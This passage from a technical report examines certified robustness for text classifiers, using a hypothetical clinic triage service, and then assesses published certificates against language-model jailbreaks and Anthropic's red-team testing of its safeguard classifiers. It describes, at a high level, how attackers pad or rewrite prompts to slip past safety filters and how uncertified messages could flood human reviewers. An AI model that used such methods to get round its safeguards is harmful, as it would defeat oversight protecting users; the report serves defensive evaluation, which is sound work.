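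This may explain part of the accuracy that *CERT-ED* lost on film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that the label of a film review is more likely to depend on a single word such as "not". At least half of the reviews had a certificate of radius 2 words, which covers removing any one "not". Keeping the same label after that removal is often harmless in a long review, but it is an error if that "not" decides the verdict.

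According to Casadio and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues tried in 2020 to verify that a classifier does not become more confident when words are removed from its input.

### Which edits change the right label?

Whether a text should keep its label after a small edit depends on the task. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) separates edits that preserve the label from edits that change it in a predictable way, such as turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza" when the task is to judge sentiment. Randomly inserted words usually preserve the label if the task is to identify a text's topic, but change it if the task is to judge grammar.

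The effect of a change can also depend on the original text. Changing a number can make a true claim false, but it usually leaves a false claim false. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) combined 553 true claims that became false and 5,578 false claims that stayed false in one group of altered claims. The right label changed in only 9% of the group, so an average over the whole group is a poor measure of whether a model detects changes that alter the label.

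Sometimes the right label is unclear after a small edit. People may disagree, for example, about how to label a review that praises a film for three paragraphs and then gives it 4/10. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) found signs that a film-review classifier relied heavily on ratings such as "8/10". In one example, a small edit changed the classifier's answer to negative although the text was still overwhelmingly positive, which looks like a mistake but may be a similarly unclear case.

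Edits that look neutral can also change the correct label. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used a language model to assess edits that replaced the group named in an online comment with another group. The model rated about half of the swaps in one set as changing the comment's toxicity. People might disagree with these ratings, but they are a reason for a moderation service to check such swaps before requiring the same label for both versions.

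### Paraphrases outside the radius

A larger radius would include more paraphrases, but also more texts with different meanings. For example, "My chest has been hurting badly since lunch" is six word edits from "severe chest pain since noon", while "no chest pain since noon" is only one edit away, so any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the denial.

Tramèr and colleagues show how hard it would be to solve this with a better distance. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one, and they prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With an aligned distance, the clinic wouldn't need a separate classifier, because it could keep one urgent and one routine example and give each new message the label of the nearer one.

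### Certifying regions of embedding space

In theory, an embedding model turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Casadio and colleagues therefore certified regions of the embedding space instead of sets of edited texts. They trained a small network to classify question embeddings and used a verifier to prove that every point in a region gets the same label.

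The tests used two datasets, one about whether a chatbot is human and one about requests for medical advice. The first has 6,800 questions, half of which should make the chatbot disclose that it is a machine. The second has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others.

The simplest regions are cubes of a fixed size around the training questions. Casadio and colleagues also altered each question with a program, by adding typing errors, changing words or rephrasing it, and drew the smallest box containing the question and its variants. They rotated the data before drawing the boxes to make them fit more tightly. The table compares these regions for a network without special training.

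| Region around each question | Chatbot: regions proved | Chatbot: altered questions inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: altered questions inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube (0.005 in each direction) | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Large cube (0.05 in each direction) | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

A high rate of successful proofs can mean little if the regions contain few altered questions. The verifier proved nearly all the small medical cubes, but together they contained only 10 of 11,209 altered questions. The larger regions contained far more questions, but the verifier could prove few of those regions. The columns for altered questions count every region, including those without a proof, so 47.67% is not the share of questions with a guarantee.

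Using a more precise verifier and training against the worst points in each box greatly increased the share of boxes with a proof, to 45.12% for the chatbot questions and 82.24% for the medical ones.

#### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the mismatch between regions of numbers and the sentences they are meant to represent. Most points in a region correspond to no sentence. Nobody can convert a region back into a list of sentences, so an operator can't read the sentences the proof covers.

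A region can also contain sentences that belong to the other class. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding falls inside a proved region, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it as asking that.

In a further experiment, Casadio and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used a wider range of variants and removed those whose embeddings were too far from the original. These are the results for their best network:

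| Measure | Chatbot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Regions proved | 21.89% | 73.47% |
| Altered questions inside proved regions | 9,530 of 44,013 (21.65%) | 10,964 of 15,530 (70.6%) |
| Regions with an embedding error (a sentence from the other class inside) | 3 of 3,400 (0.09%) | 0 of 989 |
| Altered sentences from the other class inside | 101 of 40,270 (0.25%) | 0 of 12,709 |

Embedding errors were rare. The 0.09% rate slightly understates them because it is based on all 3,400 regions, and the verifier proved only about 740. Among the proved regions, the rate is about 0.4%. Some of the errors may come from the dataset. One of its negative examples is "are robot you you a", which looks like a scrambled version of a question that requires disclosure.

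Coverage in real use is probably lower than these figures. A program made the altered questions by changing the training questions in the same ways it used to draw the boxes. A new question in a patient's own words is less likely to fall inside a box. To check whether it does, the operator has to compute the question's embedding, and could then run the classifier instead.

The method covers some paraphrases that a small edit distance leaves out, but its guarantee is harder to understand. The clinic can explain "any two words" to a patient's family more easily than it can explain what a box in 30 dimensions contains.

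### Permitting only listed edits

Developers can limit a certificate to a list of allowed edits, such as swapping synonyms or neighbouring keys, to exclude edits that change the meaning. A list of neighbouring keys rules out changing "not" to "now", because W isn't next to T. But it allows "5 mg" to become "6 mg", so someone still has to check that the list suits the task.

Limiting the type of edit is less useful. Huang and colleagues give formulas for attackers who can insert and delete words but not replace them. Ruling out replacements raises the radius from 5 to 6 when the scores are 0.95 and 0.05 and the deletion rate is 90%. It still allows the dangerous edits, since inserting or deleting one "no" can change whether the text reports a symptom.

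Even carefully chosen edits can change the label. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to rate 290 pairs of original and altered questions. The raters judged that the label still applied to 88% and 85% of the chatbot questions altered by fixed rules, but to only 78% and 70% of those rephrased by a language model. They often disagreed about which questions had kept their label. Casadio and colleagues also left negation out of the medical edits, because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the label ambiguous.

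The price of a list is losing protection against ordinary mistakes that its author didn't think of.

### Protecting negations and digits

The clinic could instead permit any edit that doesn't add, remove or change a negation or a number. Random deletion must then leave those words in every copy, so the underlying classifier always receives the "no" in "no chest pain since noon" and can respond to it. The proof for replaced words still works if all the edits are to unprotected words.

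Excluding edits that change a text's meaning removes protection where a typing error can do the most harm. If a patient types "now" for "not" or "50" for "5", the certificate doesn't apply. In many such cases no classifier could recover the intended meaning, so the clinic may lose little by accepting this limit. A message such as "patient is now suicidal" should lead to a phone call even if "now" might be a typo.

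A list of negations is also hard to complete. Patients write "dont", "w/o" and "never had any", and a list that omits such forms leaves those negations unprotected. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) examined 194 cases in which the negation "không" appeared in an informal spelling such as "ko" or "k", and found that two of the models were more sensitive to this change than others. The paper also had to exclude fixed expressions such as "không khí" ("air"), in which the word doesn't negate anything, so a list that included every "không" would protect words that don't need it.

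Even when random deletion keeps a negation, it can remove the words the negation refers to. For example, it might reduce "severe chest pain with no relief" to "pain no", which looks like a denial of pain.

### Certifying only URGENT

The clinic may not need certificates for both labels. A one-sided certificate requires urgent messages to stay URGENT under small edits and makes no promise about routine ones. For two messages that are one word edit apart, the clinic has these options:

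| Choice | "severe chest pain since noon" | "no chest pain since noon" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label both correctly | URGENT, radius 0 | ROUTINE, radius 0 | no guarantee against a changed word |
| Certify URGENT at radius 1 | URGENT | URGENT | a false alarm |
| Certify ROUTINE at radius 1 | ROUTINE | ROUTINE | a missed emergency |

The second choice takes up three minutes of a nurse's time, while the third could lead to a death. Casadio and colleagues make the same argument for filters in front of a chatbot. They verify only the class that the filter has to catch, because refusing a harmless question is an inconvenience, while answering a dangerous one could cause harm.

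With the earlier deletion rate of 60% and URGENT threshold of 20%, "severe chest pain since noon" had an URGENT score of 0.784 and a certificate of radius 1. The false alarm arises even if the underlying classifier handles denials perfectly and returns ROUTINE for every fragment that contains "no". For "no chest pain since noon", it then returns URGENT only if the program deletes "no" and keeps "chest" or "pain". The probability of this is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.384, which is above the threshold, so the smoothed system marks the denial URGENT.

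Raising the threshold to 40% would correct that label, but the first message would lose its certificate because one edit can lower its score from 0.784 to 0.384. Protecting "no" from deletion works better here. It reduces the denial's URGENT score to zero, which changes the label to ROUTINE, and the first message keeps its radius of 1 for edits that don't involve a negation.

The extra work a one-sided certificate creates depends on how many routine messages are close to urgent ones. If 2% of the national service's 9,700 daily routine messages were one word edit away from a certified urgent message, the service would get 194 false alarms a day, which would take 9 hours and 42 minutes of nurse time.

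Casadio and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. Training the chatbot filter to be stable on questions that require disclosure raised the share it caught from 91.3% to 98.9%, but lowered the share of its alarms that were correct from 95.7% to 85.1%. The tradeoff was better for medical questions, where the share caught rose from 93.3% to 97.2% and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 95.2% to 93.1%.

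A one-sided certificate is more useful in testing than on incoming messages. A clinic can take urgent test messages and measure how many are certain to stay URGENT after any single-word edit. But an incoming message labeled ROUTINE, which may go unread until Monday, has no certificate. The clinic can't tell whether it is a damaged version of an urgent message that also had no certificate.

Some tasks have no label that is safe to overuse. The colonoscopy tool chooses between several dates for the next examination, and unnecessary examinations carry risks. Its operator could limit the certificate to guaranteeing that no small edit postpones an examination. But deleting one character turns "12 mm" into "2 mm". If a 12 mm polyp calls for an early examination and that recommendation has a certificate of radius 1, the tool must also recommend an early examination for a patient whose report is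 identical except for a size of 2 mm.

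## Which deployed systems can be certified today, and at what cost?

A service with a small classifier can certify thousands of messages a day on one graphics processor. With a large language model, computing costs far more and the published proofs have gaps. In either case, paying people to read the messages that get no certificate may cost more than the computing.

### Computing time for 10,000 messages a day

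The national message service from the earlier examples receives 10,000 messages a day. If random deletion runs the classifier 5,000 times per message, the service would need 50 million runs a day.

Huang and colleagues timed *CERT-ED* with a RoBERTa classifier on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor. It took 2.4 seconds per news item, 3.3 seconds per text in the spam dataset and 5.8 seconds per satirical article. The spam texts average 228 words, and 10,000 messages of that length would take 9.2 hours. One processor could therefore handle 10,000 messages a day if they arrived evenly, one every 8.6 seconds, but a queue would form whenever they arrived more than 2.6 times as fast. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the processing time for 10,000 messages to nearly 19 hours.

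RanMASK, whose masked copies keep their full length, took 13.9 seconds per spam text. Short copies also speed up training. On four of the five datasets, training on them took less total time than training an ordinary classifier on complete texts.

Using a large language model changes the cost of certification. In a hypothetical example, a message has 300 tokens, the instruction to classify it has 100, and the model costs $1 per million tokens.

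| Set-up | Runs a day | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per message | 10,000 | 4 million | $4 |
| 5,000 copies per message, 90% of tokens deleted | 50 million | 6.5 billion | $6,500 |
| The same, if the model processes the instruction only once | 50 million | 1.5 billion | $1,500 |

The second row comes to about $2.4 million a year. A cheaper model would lower the costs in all three rows by the same proportion.

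Methods that need only a single run don't multiply the computation this way. At about 0.01 seconds per news item, LipsLev could certify 10,000 items in under two minutes, but the service would classify them less accurately.

### Sending uncertified messages to a nurse

The simplest way to use a radius is to act automatically on certified labels and have a person review the rest. In the message service, nurses already read whatever the classifier labels URGENT, so only the ROUTINE labels need certificates. Messages with a certified ROUTINE label join the ordinary queue, and a nurse reads those with an uncertified ROUTINE label the same day.

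Under this rule, if a patient's typing errors change a message's label from URGENT to ROUTINE, and those errors amount to no more than two word edits, the message goes to a nurse, except in the small share of cases where the certificate is invalid. This is because a valid certificate of radius 2 for the received text would mean that the intended text is also labelled ROUTINE. Since the intended text is labelled URGENT, the received text can't have a valid certificate. The rule offers no such protection for urgent messages that the system would mislabel even with perfect spelling.

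The workload depends on the share of messages without a certificate. This table assumes 9,700 ROUTINE labels a day and three minutes of a nurse's time per message.

| ROUTINE labels without a certificate | Messages for nurses | Nurse time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 4 hours 51 minutes |
| 5% | 485 | 24 hours 15 minutes |
| 20% | 1,940 | 97 hours |
| 50% | 4,850 | 242 hours 30 minutes |

If 20% of messages went to nurses, the service would need twelve nurses working eight-hour shifts, and the real share could be higher. Film reviews in *CERT-ED* had a median certified radius of 2 words, so an operator who required a radius of 3 would send at least half of them to people. Random deletion can't certify most very short messages, so nurses would read nearly all of them.

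Instead of routing, a service could lower the threshold for URGENT. In the earlier example, this caught 2.4 more emergencies a day but added 388 false alarms, which took about eight hours of nurse time per extra emergency caught. If typing errors hide three emergencies a day, all within the certified radius, routing takes the same nurse time per emergency when 5% of ROUTINE labels lack a certificate, and four times as much when 20% do. These numbers are also invented, but a service can make the same comparison with its own before buying anything.

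### Flooding the reviewers

Someone could exploit the rule to disrupt the service by sending many messages that get no certificate. This takes no skill, because short messages will do. A thousand of them would take up 50 hours of nurses' time, and real emergencies would wait in the same queue. The certification software can also be overloaded. At 3.3 seconds per message, one processor can handle about 26,000 messages a day, and a program can send that many in minutes.

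Limiting messages per account and grouping near-identical texts would weaken such an attack. The nurses could also read the uncertified messages from highest to lowest URGENT score, which would put most of the junk last. The service has to decide in advance what happens when the queue overflows. If the software then treats uncertified messages as routine, an attacker can remove the guarantee at any time by filling the queue.

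### Voting with a language model

Certificates for language models mostly cover small changes to a prompt, although people who try to get past safeguards usually rewrite the whole request.

Kumar and colleagues proposed one of the first such methods, erase-and-check, in 2023. It removes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on every shortened version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds no more tokens to a harmful request than the method removes, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method rejects the prompt as long as the filter flags that request.

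The number of versions to check grows quickly with the number of tokens removed. A 100-token prompt has 5,051 ways to remove up to two tokens and 166,751 ways to remove up to three. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the method needs one check for each possible length of the addition.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of erase-and-check on Llama-3-8B. Two automated attacks succeeded in 12.4% and 14.1% of cases, compared with 84.2% and 68.9% on the unprotected model, and the time per prompt rose from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds. The remaining failures are consistent with the proof, which doesn't cover other kinds of change or requests that the filter misses even when they are unaltered.

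Later methods use votes. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify a language model that the operator can reach only through queries. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text and replaces random words in each with near-synonyms.
3. It converts the copies to embeddings, groups them by similarity and discards all but the largest group.
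4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the program calculates a radius from the votes.

Wang and colleagues presented their method at AAAI-26, a peer-reviewed conference. With GPT-3.5, its average radius was 1.58 replaced words for short film reviews and 3.51 for news items, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts. However, the method's guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" suggests.

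The radius applies to the shortened text, so one changed word in a patient's message could count as several changes if it alters which words the language model keeps.

The calculation also depends on a factor γ, the largest chance that the answer changes when at least one of the attacker's words survives in a copy. The theorem requires this worst-case value, but Wang and colleagues substitute the winning label's share of the vote, which they justify by assuming that two events are approximately independent. This substitution can change the radius. For a ten-word text in which each copy keeps two original words and the vote is 85% to 15%, the radius is 2 with the substitute and 1 with γ at its maximum of 1.

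Using synonyms as replacements also violates an assumption of the proof. The proof assumes that the copies of two texts are identical once the program has replaced every word in which the texts differ. This is true if the replacements don't depend on the words they replace, but synonyms do. A synonym for "severe" is not a synonym for "no", so copies of "severe chest pain" and "no chest pain" would still differ after the replacement.

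Cheng and colleagues use a simpler vote in their own method. They leave the system's fixed instructions intact, hide a random part of the user's text, and fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from what remains. With 70% of the user's tokens visible and 100,000 copies, they report an average radius of 14.6 replaced tokens against one attack.

The proof doesn't support that figure. Let ρ be the chance that a copy shows none of the attacker's tokens. Under the theorem as stated, a certificate requires the top label to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ), which is always larger. If 70% of the tokens stay visible and the attacker changes one, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. No lead can be greater than 1, so by the proof, this setting can't certify even a single changed token.

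The published radius is too large even under the theorem's weaker condition, because a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence would give a radius of at most 7 tokens. The same preprint reports that an automated attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result doesn't depend on the proof and may well hold, but it is ordinary test evidence and not a certified guarantee.

### Conversations and embeddings

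A conversation gives an attacker several attempts. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe on each turn, its chance of staying safe for ten turns is at least 0.95^10, or about 60%. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this bound in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They sort the states of a conversation into four clusters, estimate how likely the model is to stay safe within each cluster and when moving between clusters, and calculate the path on which it is least likely to stay safe.

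The attacker may make up to five character edits to a reference message in each turn. For GPT-4o, the method gives a probability of at least 0.55 that a conversation stays safe for five turns, and at least 0.32 for ten. Simply multiplying the per-turn probabilities gives lower bounds of 0.44 and 0.20. In tests, between 62% and 88% of conversations stayed safe, depending on their length and the attack.

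Even if these bounds are correct, a guarantee of 0.55 allows nearly half of all conversations to go wrong. The bounds also rest on estimates from only 100 samples per cluster, whereas a true lower bound has to hold for the most damaging permitted edit in the most vulnerable state. The clusters come from 500 harmless conversations, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may not cover the states an attacker brings about. They intend the method for audits before release, which take about 2.5 hours per model on one A100.

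*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a detector that reads a prompt token by token and updates a list of numbers, its state. The certificate covers a small shift in every number of every token's embedding. Each update multiplies the existing uncertainty in the state by at most some factor and adds the uncertainty from the new token. With a factor of 0.9 and 0.01 of new uncertainty per token, the total never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. With a factor of 1.1, the bound becomes useless, passing 1,000 within 100 tokens.

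Training the detector to keep the factor below 1 raised the certified share of toxic comments from 41% to 59%. The proof has no sampling error, but it covers only a small linear classifier, not the larger detector that Thapliyal tested on harmful prompts. That detector takes about 5 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, but a simple logistic regression matched or beat it on every detection measure. An attacker who replaces a single word may move the embedding much further than the permitted shift.

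| Method | Permitted change | Guarantee | What it rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | added tokens, up to a limit | a harmful prompt stays flagged | the filter flags the original request | preprint in 2023 |
| Wang and colleagues | replaced words in a shortened text | same answer, at 95% confidence | an independence assumption, and synonyms that don't depend on the hidden words | peer-reviewed |
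| Cheng and colleagues | replaced tokens in the user's text | same label, at 99.9% confidence | a condition that the proof doesn't support | preprint |
| Liu and colleagues | five character edits per turn | a minimum chance that a conversation stays safe | samples and clusters that capture the worst case | preprint |
| Thapliyal | small shifts in embeddings | same label, with certainty | a linear classifier | preprint |

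None of these gives the operator of a current chatbot a sound guarantee against the changes that its users are likely to make.

### How Anthropic supports its safeguard classifiers

Anthropic's evidence for the classifiers that screen its models for help with weapons comes from tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that paid testers spent about 1,736 hours making roughly 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack worked on all eight questions.

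The new system's lower vulnerability rate could be due to chance. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. If the new system were no better, they would be expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the design immediately before it, that chance would be almost 50%. Both calculations generously assume that attempts are independent, but testers learn from their failures.

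In the earlier design, the paid testers found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found broadly effective attacks using automated tools and substantial effort.

In a December 2025 trial on ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first classifier passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. The previous generation refused 0.073% in a side-by-side comparison, so the improvement was modest. The reduction in computation was much larger, as the new system uses only 3.5% as much as the previous generation.

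This design would be hard to combine with voting. The first classifier adds little computation because it reuses numbers that Claude already computes while writing an answer. To vote on altered copies, the operator would have to run Claude on every copy and repeat the vote as the answer grew. Certifying only the second classifier wouldn't be enough, because an edit could stop the first from passing a prompt to the second.

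There is also no nurse to read the uncertified cases, so the system would have to refuse them or let them through. If 5% of prompts lacked a certificate and the system refused them all, it would refuse 100 times as many prompts as it flagged in the trial.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* reported in 2022 that no certified system was known to be in use, though this may be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues present no certificates as evidence, and European law doesn't require any.

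### What a certificate adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The message service might want to argue that typing errors hide no more than one emergency a month. Its argument would need several parts:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system recognises urgent messages when the spelling is correct | tests on labelled messages |
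| Patients rarely make more than two word edits' worth of errors | a sample of real messages with corrected copies |
| Up to two word edits can't keep an urgent message from a nurse | certificates and the routing rule |
| Nurses read uncertified messages the same day | records of reading times |
| All of this is still true | continuous monitoring |

Certificates support only the third claim, for which they are better evidence than an attack that found nothing.

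The second claim may be the weakest. At the earlier error rate of 1% of characters, only about one in eight 500-character messages contains two errors or fewer. For the rest, even a valid certificate may not cover the intended text. The service could require a larger radius, but then more messages would go to the nurses.

There is a good case for spending the effort elsewhere. If the classifier also mislabels 2% of correctly spelled urgent messages, those mistakes cause the service to miss six emergencies a day, twice as many as typing errors do. Better training data or a second nurse might prevent more harm than any certificate. Monitoring and human review can also catch failures that no certificate covers.

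The service can get most of the benefit of routing without certificates. With two labels and a fixed deletion rate, the radius depends only on the share of the vote, so a vote of 100 copies puts the messages in nearly the same order as a vote of 5,000, with a fiftieth of the computation. Nurses can then start with the messages whose votes were closest. The other 4,900 copies are needed only if somebody requires a proof as well as a good ranking.

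For most live services, tests, monitoring and review should probably come first. For the safeguards of large language models, they are the only usable evidence so far.

A service with a small classifier can certify a fixed set of urgent test messages each time the supplier delivers a new version, which takes less computation than certifying every message. Certifying 3,000 messages of about 230 words takes less than three hours on one A100. If the share of messages certified falls sharply between versions, the service can ask the supplier why before any patient depends on the new one.
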